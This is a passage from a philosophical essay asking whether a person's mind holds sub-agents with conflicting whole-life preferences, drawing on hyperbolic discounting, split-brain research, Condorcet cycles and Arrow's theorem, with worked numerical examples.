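We could say that Harriet's mind contains subsystems with final preferences, meaning that they want things for their own sake. One subsystem wants cigarettes, another wants healthy lungs at seventy, and at eleven o'clock the first controlled her hands. We can call this the *agents* reading.

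On the *inputs* reading, Harriet makes a single evaluation that includes both the pleasure of smoking and the risk to her lungs. A traveller who can't decide whether to book a cheap but cramped flight is also weighing two considerations, and we don't infer that one part of her wants to save money and another wants legroom. Harriet simply gave the pleasure of smoking more weight at night than she had in the morning.

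On the *slip* reading, she preferred throughout not to smoke, but failed to act on that preference. She was tired, someone held out a packet, and out of habit she took a cigarette, the way people who have moved house sometimes drive to their old address.

Stable aims would be some evidence for the agents reading. If Harriet blocked one route to cigarettes and kept finding herself on another, that would be a reason to think that something in her was pursuing them. Strategic behaviour between the parts would be better evidence, provided that both parts did it. When Harriet throws her cigarettes overboard in the morning, she shows that she can anticipate what she will do at night. If she also left a packet in her winter coat that same morning, apparently by accident, that would be much more striking, because it would suggest that the part that wants to smoke was planning too.

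If the conflict persists after reflection, the slip reading is probably wrong. Drivers who notice that they are heading for their old address turn round without feeling torn. The conflict may still involve only two inputs, though, since travellers can think carefully and still want both money and legroom. A steady rate of exchange would favour the inputs reading. If adding a pound to the price of a packet always did as much to stop Harriet smoking as a slightly worse cough, whatever the hour, she would probably be weighing both on one scale.

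### Plato's thirsty man

The best-known argument that the mind has parts is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Plato assumes that one thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A thirsty man who refuses a drink is both drawn to it and holding back from it. Plato concludes that one part of the man's soul urges him to drink and a different part forbids it. He divides the soul into three parts: reason, appetite, and *spirit*, the source of anger and concern for honour. He distinguishes spirit from appetite with the story of Leontius, who longed to look at some executed corpses, was disgusted with himself, and finally ran up to them cursing his own eyes.

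The argument shows that the thirsty man has two opposed desires, but not that they belong to two different parts of him. The traveller is drawn to the flight by its price and put off by its seats, and we can explain this by pointing to those two features.

In Book IX, Plato describes people ruled by the love of wisdom, of honour or of gain, and says that each, if asked which life is the most pleasant, would praise his own. These are judgments about whole lives, but they are made by whole people, each ruled by one part. It doesn't follow that the love of gain has its own opinion about lives in someone ruled by the love of wisdom.

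### Schelling's alarm clock

The economist Thomas Schelling, known for studying how hostile states bind themselves to threats and promises, noticed that people use similar tactics on themselves. They put the alarm clock across the room so they have to get up to silence it, or give a friend their car keys before they start drinking. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he discusses a woman who asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she begs for it, and then begs for it. He describes such people as having rival selves that take turns in command, and doesn't assume that the earlier self should always prevail.

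The woman in labour's reversal is hard to explain as a slip, because she isn't confused or careless at either time and she means both requests. But in most of Schelling's examples, only one side plans. Someone moves the clock in the evening, and no other part of them gets up at midnight to move it back. We would expect this of a single person who can foresee that their preference will change.

### A worked example of hyperbolic discounting

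The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained how such a change could happen in *Specious Reward* (1975). People and animals seem to discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, and the usual formula for this is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where *V* is the reward's present value, *A* is its value on arrival, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose Harriet's ship calls at a port where she can spend her money on a night out, worth 60 to her when it comes. Five days later it calls at another port, where she could instead spend the money on a day worth 100. With *k* at 0.2 per day, the two rewards are worth this much to her as the ship approaches the first port.

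| Days until first port | Night out (60) | Day at second port (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| 2.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |

Ten days before her ship docks, Harriet intends to save her money. Two and a half days before, the smaller reward of spending it appeals to her as much as saving it, and by the time the ship docks she clearly prefers to spend it. Once the night is over and the money is gone, she may well wish she had kept it.

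This reversal can't happen with ordinary exponential discounting. If Harriet discounted by 5 percent a day, the day at the second port would be worth about 1.29 times as much as the night out, however far away both of them were. The reversal happens under the hyperbolic formula because an extra five days adds 1 to the number we divide by. This doubles the number when the night out is immediate, but raises it only from 3 to 4 when the night out is ten days away.

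So one person with one formula can change her mind in the way Schelling describes, and she can plan against the change without containing a second planner. Ainslie showed this with ten pigeons in 1974. A pigeon that pecked a certain key got a little food at once, and one that left the key alone got more food slightly later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a key of a different colour beforehand, which stopped the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten consistently pecked this key, and they left it alone when it no longer had that effect. Unless we want to say that these pigeons had rival selves, committing oneself in advance is weak evidence that the parts of a mind are agents.

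### Successive interests

Ainslie uses the language of bargaining in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and elsewhere. He calls the processes that have grown up around getting a particular reward an *interest*. Harriet's interest in nights out dominates for a couple of days each time she nears the first port, and her long-range interest in saving dominates the rest of the time. The interest in saving can't permanently eliminate the other, because the night out is rewarding when it comes.

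Harriet also can't bind the person she will be on the next voyage, but she can predict what that person will do. If she goes out tonight, she has good evidence that she will go out every time, and if she holds back, she has some reason to trust herself in future. Her choice tonight therefore becomes a choice between going out every time and holding back every time.

Suppose the ship repeats the route every ten days, and she is already standing on the dock. For a single visit, the night out wins by 60 to 50. For four visits, the nights out are worth

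60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6,

and the days at the second port are worth

50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2.

She saves her money as long as she believes that she will make all four choices the same way. Ainslie compares this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat, and one act of cheating can end the cooperation. For Harriet, the equivalent of cheating is making an exception. If tonight is her birthday, she can go out and still expect to save next time, so she has to settle with her future selves which occasions count as exceptions.

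This account explains much, including why people who break a resolution once often give it up altogether, but it assumes little about the parts. Ainslie's interests differ in when their rewards arrive, and we can calculate what each one "wants" from a single discount curve. They bargain in the sense that Harriet's choice tonight depends on what she expects to choose later. This description fits a single evaluator whose preferences change over time at least as well as it fits several parts with preferences of their own.

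### A hidden master

Wei Dai's post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a simple imaginary agent made of two sub-agents that really do have different goals. He offers it as a test for anyone who proposes to extract a person's preferences and put them into a consistent form. The "master" stands for the unconscious parts of a mind, and its final preferences are for health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious parts and controls everything the agent says and does.

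The master can't act directly, so it rewards and punishes the slave with pleasure and pain, and it can change what the slave wants as an end in itself. For example, it might make the slave obsessed with number theory because mathematicians have status. If politics later offers more status, the slave suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should devote itself to public life. The slave doesn't know why, because it doesn't know the master exists.

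Dai points out that this agent resembles people. It sincerely says that it loves mathematics for its own sake. It may seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once its power is secure. It wants pleasure but wouldn't want a wire in its brain that delivered pleasure all day. A person with such a wire would be unlikely to gain status or sex, so the master has given the slave an aversion to the wire.

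To say what this agent prefers, we might treat it as one individual whose real goals are the master's. The love of mathematics is then only a means, like a subgoal in a computer program. Or we might count only the slave's preferences, because the slave is the conscious one, but then the answer depends on which week we ask. Dai finds this randomness wrong, though a commenter on the post replies that people don't love their partners any less for having met them by chance.

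The model's great advantage here is that the master looks a long way ahead, but we have very little evidence for the model. The same commenter suggests that what Dai calls the master is really evolution, which shaped the brain long ago and doesn't monitor anyone now. The commenter argues that a real master could turn pain off whenever it was useless, so torture wouldn't hurt. Mathematics also seems a poor way for a master to pursue status and sex. Far more people work hard at it than become famous for it, and another commenter notes that Newton, who did become famous, never had children. A general tendency to become absorbed in whatever one's society encourages would explain strange hobbies just as well, without a master. Dai presents the model as a toy and says that it leaves out weakness of will entirely.

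### Money today or money later

Brain imaging seemed to offer a more direct way to look for parts. Economists often simplify the hyperbolic curve by giving an immediate reward its full value *u* and a reward that arrives after *t* periods a value of βδᵗ*u*. Here β is a number below 1 that penalizes any reward that isn't immediate, and δ is ordinary patience. In an example from *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, someone prefers €10 today to €12 in two weeks, but might not prefer €10 in one week to €12 in three. If β is 0.8 and we ignore δ, the first choice is between values of 10 and 9.6, and the second is between 8 and 9.6.

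In 2004, Samuel McClure and others tested whether β and δ correspond to different systems in the brain. They scanned 14 people who were choosing between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from zero to six weeks, with at least two weeks between the options. Participants were paid according to one of their choices, picked at random. Several areas, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. These areas receive many connections from the brain's dopamine system, which is central to motivation. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active for every choice, whatever the delay. When people could have money that day but chose to wait, these areas were more active than the first group. When people took the immediate money, the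 two groups were about equally active.

*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended these findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

A simpler explanation for the extra activity is that people value immediate money more. If the ventral striatum responds to how attractive an option is, it will respond more to money today even if it isn't a special system for impatience. The 2004 researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for value, but they estimated value by assuming a constant discount rate of 7.5 percent a week. People with hyperbolic preferences don't have a constant rate, so the adjustment could have understated the value of immediate rewards.

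Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), measured each person's own discount curve instead. On every trial, people chose between $20 now and a larger, later sum whose size and delay varied. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed money. All three areas had been assigned to the supposed impatient system, which should have responded little to rewards months away. In a later experiment, they found that activity in these areas followed value whether or not an immediate reward was on offer.

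This is good evidence against a brain divided into one part that favors immediate rewards and another that favors later ones. A meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, supports the same conclusion. The regions active in impulsive choices largely overlap with those that track subjective value, and no region was consistently active across the studies of patient choices.

It doesn't prove there is only one value signal, though. When the immediate and long-term rewards are separate options, each has its own delay, and one signal can represent the value of both. Economides, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, designed a task in which a single action could have different immediate and long-term values. They found that the anterior caudate, a structure deep in the brain, represented the immediate value, while the ventromedial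 prefrontal cortex represented the long-term value. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting*, a study of how brain regions work together, did not settle whether there is one system or two. It suggests that delayed choice draws on separate processes for valuing the options, controlling oneself and imagining the outcome.

Even if the two-system account had held up completely, none of these results would show that parts of the brain are agents with their own preferences. A part that responds to immediate reward could just supply one of the inputs to a choice. To show that it had a preference, we would need to see it pursue the reward by different routes, which it can't do while someone in a scanner compares $20 with $35.

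### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a different division, between wanting a reward and enjoying it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. For *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed up to 99 percent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. Rats with losses this severe will starve next to food unless someone feeds them. Yet the rats still showed the normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths.

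An animal can also want a reward more without liking it more. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70 percent more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses, but their faces showed no sign that they liked it any better.

If people are like the mutant mice, as Berridge argues addicts are, Harriet could want a cigarette intensely without expecting to enjoy it, enjoying it, or thinking it worth having. This supports the slip reading most. The sight of a lighter might have set off her urge at eleven, and the urge might be very weak evidence of what she prefers. It isn't a clear case of a second agent, because only the pull of a reward grew in the mice. That pull can vary in strength, and we don't have to attribute a plan to it.

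### Two hemispheres

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual input from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research, describes a patient, Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but couldn't explain why.

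*A Divided Mind* (1977), by Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga, describes an early case in which a patient gave two different answers about the career he wanted. The patient, a teenager known as P.S., could understand and spell words with his right hemisphere. When the researchers asked him aloud what he wanted to be, he said a draughtsman. When they showed the key part of the question only to his right hemisphere, he spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles.

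Two answers may be too little evidence for that conclusion. Teenagers often name different jobs on different days, and P.S. gave one answer in speech and the other by spelling. People with intact brains also contradict themselves when the way they have to answer changes, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers did.

The classic picture has also become less secure. Yair Pinto and colleagues, in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), tested two patients extensively. As expected, the patients couldn't compare shapes on the left with shapes on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, where it was and often what it was, and they could do so equally well with either hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Pinto, Villa and colleagues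 similarly find, in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), that automatic processes are split and conscious ones are unified.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres could be cueing each other. The hemisphere that saw the object might make a tiny movement of the eyes or face that reveals the object's location to the other. Patients have had years to learn to do this. This explanation is hard to rule out, but such cues can convey a location, or an item from a short list, more easily than anything complicated.

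De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet settle it. They propose an experiment that would test preferences directly. A patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity. Researchers would read this signal from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time.

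Disagreement would be strong evidence of two choosers, but agreement would be harder to interpret, because two choosers who had shared one life until the operation might have the same favourites. To learn about preferences between lives, someone would also have to ask questions like the one P.S. answered, repeat them months later, and get the same disagreement.

The most recent work suggests that the split brain is a poor guide to ordinary minds. Tyler Santander and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), scanned a new group of patients. One of them still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum because his surgeon had to stop early. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, a report from the researchers' university, the team expected to find a lot of disconnection in this man but found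 none six years after the operation. If a centimetre of fibres is enough to prevent disconnection, an intact brain is unlikely to contain two people.

Some patients have a hand that interferes with what they are doing, for example by reaching for clothes they don't want to wear. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that they experience this as a badly behaved limb and don't report another personality taking over. That isn't conclusive, since a second personality without speech could hardly report itself. But reaching for unwanted clothes doesn't show any preference about the next forty years.

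### When is an impulse a mistake?

Russell mostly adopts the slip reading. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he lists short-sightedness, weakness of will and emotion among the ways people depart from rationality. He also mentions "emotional subsystems", which drive people to do things they later regret, such as losing their temper. But he thinks a machine has to discount the outburst to find the person's real preference, just as it has to discount Lee Sedol's losing moves at Go.

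This is often right. Suppose Harriet screams at the captain because she thinks he has docked her pay, but she has misread her payslip. When she realizes her mistake, she stops being angry. A machine that concluded she wanted the captain to suffer would have misunderstood her.

Now suppose she read the payslip correctly. The captain has been cheating the crew for a year, and she has kept quiet because she needs the job. In the morning she says she wishes she hadn't shouted. On Russell's description this is still a lapse, because she regrets it. But her regret may mainly be fear of losing the job, and it is at least as plausible that her anger expressed something she cares about and normally suppresses.

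Regret also doesn't always favour restraint. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that when people look back over a long period, they regret choosing work over pleasure more than choosing pleasure over work. If regret showed which choice was the mistake, the same evening of work could be sensible when judged a week later and a mistake when judged five years later.

Russell's own test, minimal rationality, doesn't help much here either. Harriet knows exactly how to smoke a cigarette and how to throw a packet overboard. She makes both choices without any difficult calculation, so by this test, at night she prefers to smoke and in the morning she prefers not to.

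It is more useful to ask how much of the impulse remains when Harriet is calm, informed and planning ahead. If she would gladly take a pill that removed the craving for good, and wouldn't feel that she had given anything up, the craving probably isn't part of what she prefers. If she would rather keep one cigarette after dinner on Sundays, smoking has some value for her even when she is calm, and at eleven o'clock that value had too much weight.

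Someone who accepts the agents reading will object that this is like asking one party to a dispute to judge it, since calm Harriet is the one who wants healthy lungs. That's a fair objection, so we should also ask her at eleven o'clock, when we can offer her a cigarette immediately and the pill to take the next day. If she accepts both, her craving was for that cigarette, not for a life of smoking. If she refuses the pill every night and asks for it every morning, the agents reading begins to look much more plausible.

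### How far ahead can a part look?

In one sense, a subsystem can easily have preferences over whole lives. Suppose a craving concerns only whether Harriet smokes in the next hour. We can still use it to rank complete lives, by putting every life in which she does above every life in which she doesn't and treating all other pairs as ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it doesn't distinguish dying at sixty from dying at ninety, or peace from nuclear war.

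The ranking also changes, because an hour later the craving concerns a different hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, forty years of cravings would produce 233,600 rankings. These cravings don't seem to work like a single subsystem that wants as much smoking as possible over Harriet's life. Such a subsystem would have a reason to look after her lungs, and to give up smoking for a month if that would let her smoke for another ten years. Smokers do buy cartons before a long voyage, which looks like foresight on behalf of later cravings, but they plan the purchase with the same abilities they use to plan to quit.

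The same is true of most of the parts for which there is decent evidence. A fit of anger usually passes by the next morning, and the laboratory studies of delayed choice cover weeks or months and modest sums of money. The divided hemispheres could in principle each rank lives, but almost nobody has had the operation, and researchers still disagree about whether it leaves one chooser or two. Dai's master has the right kind of long-range goals, but there is hardly any evidence for it. The case for literal subsystems with whole-life preferences in an ordinary mind is therefore weak.

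The case for lasting conflict between final preferences is much stronger. Harriet's attachment to her parents and her love of the sea may both last for decades, lead her to make plans, and survive any amount of calm reflection. Each could give her a ranking of many lives, and the two rankings would differ. We don't know that they belong to separate agents. The inputs reading fits them well as long as Harriet has a settled way of weighing one against the other, which she may lack when she is still torn after the films.

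## What does conflict between the parts put out of reach?

We can work out what a lasting conflict would cost Harriet without settling whether her parts are really agents. Suppose she has two subsystems, ambition and attachment, and each can rank every life open to her. She has come ashore and can now lead one of four lives. (The letters start afresh here, so A is no longer the library.)

| Life | Ambition | Attachment |
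|---|---|---|
| A: She runs restaurants on three continents and misses both her parents' funerals | 10 | 0 |
| B: She washes up in her aunt's café and sees her family every day | 0 | 10 |
| C: She owns a good restaurant an hour from home | 6 | 6 |
| D: She owns a mediocre restaurant three hours from home | 4 | 4 |

Each number shows how far a life satisfies that subsystem, and 10 means completely. Life A is the only one that completely satisfies ambition, but it doesn't satisfy attachment at all, and the reverse is true of Life B. No life scores 10 in both columns, so Harriet has *incompatible preferences*, meaning final preferences that no available life fully satisfies together.

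In the table, both subsystems prefer C to D, so Harriet has no reason to choose D while she can have C. The other three lives are *Pareto-optimal*, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. This means she can't exchange any of them for a life that is better by some subsystem's ranking and worse by none. Any move away from A lowers ambition's score, any move away from B lowers attachment's, and any move away from C lowers at least one of them.

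Passing this test doesn't show that a life is especially good. Life A passes although attachment gets nothing from it, and Harriet could sensibly prefer life D, even though D fails.

The test also doesn't determine which of A, B and C is best for her. C looks like the natural compromise only because we are reading the two columns as if they used the same units. If the numbers record only order, we could write C as (1, 1) and D as (0.5, 0.5) without changing either subsystem's ranking, but C would then look like a poor compromise. Even with the original numbers, adding them up puts C first, while counting attachment twice puts B first. "Best for Harriet" is undefined until something settles how to weigh one subsystem's satisfaction against the other's.

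She might settle the conflict herself by watching all four films and firmly preferring C. She would then have the whole-life preference that Russell's model requires, and ambition and attachment would just be two of the things that went into it. The difficulty arises if she has only the two rankings and no overall preference.

### Conflicts that money can fix

Many clashes between ambition and attachment are much less serious. A critic might plan to visit Harriet's restaurant on the night of her father's seventieth birthday. Ambition wants her in the kitchen and attachment wants her at the party, but neither cares about the date for its own sake. If the critic can come another night, the conflict disappears. Information can also remove a conflict. Ambition might favour moving to the capital only because Harriet thinks critics never leave it, and she would stop wanting to move if she learned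 that they do.

These conflicts are over means, while the conflict in the table is between final preferences. Even so, the conflict in the table depends on which lives are available. If fast, cheap flights let Harriet run restaurants on three continents and eat with her parents every Sunday, she might have a fifth life that scored (10, 10). None of the other four would then be Pareto-optimal.

Some conflicts would remain however much money a person had. If ambition wants Harriet to be someone whose work matters more to her than anything else, and attachment wants her family to matter more to her than anything else, no life can satisfy both, because the two descriptions contradict each other. Most real conflicts probably fall between this kind and the kind that money could fully resolve. More money would let Harriet buy more flights, for example, but it wouldn't give her more Sundays.

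### Three parts and a circle

Two subsystems can't settle a disagreement by voting, because the vote is always tied. With three, there is always a majority between any two options if no subsystem is indifferent, so a third might seem to make disagreements easier to settle.

Suppose Harriet also has a subsystem for curiosity and is choosing between three lives. She can run a restaurant in a distant city, run a café at home, or cook on a ship that stops at her home port every month. Ambition likes the ship least, because she would be working for someone else. Attachment likes the city least, because she would rarely get home.

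| Subsystem | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | City | Home | Sea |
| Attachment | Home | Sea | City |
| Curiosity | Sea | City | Home |

If a majority of her parts decides, Harriet prefers the city to home, because ambition and curiosity do; home to the sea, because ambition and attachment do; and the sea to the city, because attachment and curiosity do. Her preferences form a cycle, even though each part ranks the three options consistently.

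The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785. Whatever life Harriet picks, a majority of her parts would rather have another. If she compares two lives and then compares the winner with the third, the life she leaves until last always wins. She ends up with the city if she compares home and the sea first, and with the sea if she compares the city and home first.

Cycles like this arise only when the subsystems disagree in a particular way. Each subsystem can rank three lives in six ways without ties, which makes 216 combinations for three subsystems, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, Harriet would face a cycle in one case out of 18. But the lives that people agonise over tend to be good in different ways, so cycles may be more common among hard choices than this figure suggests.

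### Intelligent, beautiful or rich

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in real people, and reported the results in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, whom he described by their intelligence, beauty and wealth:

- **Intelligence:** x came first, then y, then z.
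- **Beauty:** y came first, then z, then x.
- **Wealth:** z came first, then x, then y.

The students saw only two partners at a time, with each pair shown on a different occasion, and couldn't answer that they were indifferent. Seventeen of them, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May suggested that these students had picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

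The number of cycles is close to what chance would produce. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so 62 coin-tossers would produce about 15 or 16. But about half of their cycles would go in each direction, whereas all 17 of May's went in the direction that a majority of criteria would predict. If each cycle had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 17 going in that direction would have been 1 in 131,072.

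May concluded that utility theory can't represent people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations. This seems too strong, since 45 of his 62 students gave answers consistent with a ranking. The students also knew only three things about each partner, and counting advantages is a natural shortcut with so little information.

Later evidence is mixed. In 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then repeated the questions two months later. He recorded 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but fewer than 10 percent of those from the first round recurred. He attributed most of them to carelessness. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports an experiment closer to May's, in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Four models that require transitive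 preferences all accounted for the choices better than four that don't.

Experimenters can still produce cycles by designing the options carefully. For example, suppose there are three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays £2, £4 or £9, the second £1, £6 or £8, and the third £3, £5 or £7. All three are worth £5 on average. If we draw a prize from any two and compare them, the first lottery beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third equally often, and so does the third against the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries around a paradox of this sort. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they allowed for the possibility that people had transitive preferences and made random errors.

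People usually rank options consistently, but some prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when each option beats the next on most criteria. Voting subsystems would produce this pattern, but so would one person who counted reasons for and against. The answers of May's students are therefore evidence of cycles but not of subsystems.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings, and Harriet might hope to find a better one. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits what she can hope for. He was writing about societies, but we can state his conditions for the parts of a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

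- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for any rankings the parts might have. With the 13 possible rankings of three lives, three parts can have 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- *Ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every part prefers X to Y, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single part always gets its way whenever it has a preference.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the result ranks X and Y depends only on how the parts rank X and Y, and not on where they put any third option.

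Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions.

We can see roughly why by leaving out curiosity. Ambition ranks the city first, then home, then the sea, while attachment ranks home first, then the sea, then the city. Suppose our method sides with ambition and puts the city above home. Both parts prefer home to the sea, so by weak Pareto the method puts home above the sea. By the ordering condition, it must then put the city above the sea. Attachment prefers the sea to the city, so the method has sided with ambition on this pair too. By independence, it must do so whenever the two parts disagree in this way about the city and the sea, wherever they rank home. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the method must side with ambition on every pair, which makes ambition a dictator. Declaring a tie between the city and home wouldn't avoid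 this, because the same steps would put the city above the sea.

People often give up independence, the requirement that the overall order of two lives depend only on how each part orders those two. The Borda count, for example, violates it. Suppose three parts each give four points to their favourite of four lives, three to the next, then two and one. One part ranks the lives P, Q, R, S, and the other two rank them Q, P, R, S, so Q wins by 11 points to 10. If the first part now moves Q to the bottom of its list, Q gets 9 points and P wins with 10, even though no part has changed its order of P and Q.

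This looks like a flaw in an election, because voters can exploit it by lying about their preferences. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. The objection is weaker in Harriet's case, because there is little evidence that her parts can plan and deceive one another.

### Does it apply inside one head?

In a 1986 chapter, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker. They named the chapter after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, discusses the common view that theories of individual choice face far fewer difficulties than theories of collective choice. That view rests on the assumption that a person's choices reflect underlying preferences, which we can measure if her choices are consistent enough. But if Harriet has to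 construct her preferences from several conflicting rankings, she may have the same difficulty as a committee.

She can have this problem without having inner agents. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, describes a single engineer ranking three designs. The ranking is a, b, d by weight; b, d, a by power-to-weight ratio; and d, a, b by cost. This is the same circle as the city, home and the sea, though only one person is judging. So we can't dismiss the theorem just by saying that ambition and attachment are only inputs to one evaluation.

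Arrow's condition that the combined preferences form a ranking is easier to defend for a person than for a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that voting and markets don't presuppose a "social entity" with preferences of its own, so there is no reason to expect their results to form a ranking. Levi (1982) notes that one could reply by treating some groups as agents. That is controversial for a nation, but Harriet is plainly an agent, since she has one body and will live one life. If her preferences run in a circle, she has no favourite to choose, and the life she gets depends on the order in which she compares the possible lives.

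Unrestricted domain is harder to defend. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to someone weighing moral values, because each value allows only one ranking of the same options. A cruel act can't rank above a kind one in terms of kindness, for example, whereas voters can change their minds about the candidates. A method for weighing values such as kindness and honesty therefore doesn't have to work for all 2,197 combinations of rankings, most of which could never occur.

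This argument works well for values but less well for subsystems. Harriet's attachment may favour the café while her parents are alive and the city after her sister moves there. If her parts can change what they want, a method that works only for their current rankings may fail next year. Perhaps she could find a new method then, but it would be odd to call the results her settled preference.

Another version of the theorem applies to a single set of rankings. It replaces independence with *neutrality*, which requires the method to treat two pairs of options alike if the parts line up in the same way on both. For example, if the method sides with ambition when attachment and curiosity oppose it over which job Harriet takes, it must also side with ambition when they oppose it over whether she misses a funeral. I can't see why anyone would accept this for a person. Harriet might reasonably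 follow ambition about jobs and attachment about funerals, because the two are different. According to *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) and a later version of that article, Hurley also objected to the conditions behind these single-profile results, on the grounds that they conflict with supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other respect.

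### Comparing strengths

The most important difference between a mind and a society may be how much information is available. Arrow's framework contains only rankings. If ambition prefers the city to home and attachment prefers home to the city, the framework can't represent that one preference is strong and the other weak. Arrow left this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to escape the theorem unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

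Arrow's reason seems weaker within one mind. Harriet's ambition and attachment are in the same brain, and she can feel both. When she says she would mind losing the restaurant much more than missing Sunday lunch, she seems to be making the kind of comparison that Arrow ruled out between people. If such comparisons are accurate, many methods can satisfy the rest of his conditions.

Even rough comparisons would help. For example, each subsystem could grade the lives instead of just ranking them, and we could take the middle of the three grades for each life.

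| Life | Ambition | Attachment | Curiosity | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| Home | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| Sea | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, but the circle is gone and the city comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But it works only if the parts use the grades in the same way. The city wins here because curiosity grades its second choice good, while ambition and attachment grade theirs acceptable. If curiosity just grades more generously than the others, the city's win means nothing. When the parts may have very different standards, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

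Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about choosing between theories. Samir Okasha suggested that scientists can escape Arrow's theorem by using richer information than rankings, such as probabilities. As Gaertner reports, Jacob Stegenga replied that scientists have only rankings in most interesting cases. They can tell that one theory is simpler and another more accurate, but not how much simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

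Harriet could be in the same position with ambition and attachment. If she traded one for the other at a steady rate, that would suggest that her mind compares their strengths, but we would also expect it if they were only inputs to one evaluation. Her position is therefore worst if her parts resemble separate agents, because we then have the least reason to expect a common scale for their strengths.

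Even if she could compare her desires on a common scale, that wouldn't settle how much their strength should count. She might find that at eleven o'clock her craving for a cigarette was stronger than her love of her parents, and still be quite sure that this was no reason to put smoking first.

### Every part gets a veto

If the strengths aren't comparable, Harriet can stop requiring a ranking that covers every pair. In the *unanimity model*, she prefers X to Y only if at least one subsystem prefers X and no subsystem objects. This avoids comparing strengths, because any objection blocks a change, however mild.

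The four lives at the start of the section make six pairs, and in the model Harriet has a preference in only one, C over D. In each of the other five she has no preference, because one subsystem objects whichever life she chooses. Her ranking is transitive but very incomplete.

This fits some of what people report when they are torn. If Life A let Harriet get to her mother's funeral, attachment might score it 1 instead of 0, but would still object to choosing it over C. The improvement wouldn't settle her choice, just as a small raise didn't settle the choice between the library and the ships.

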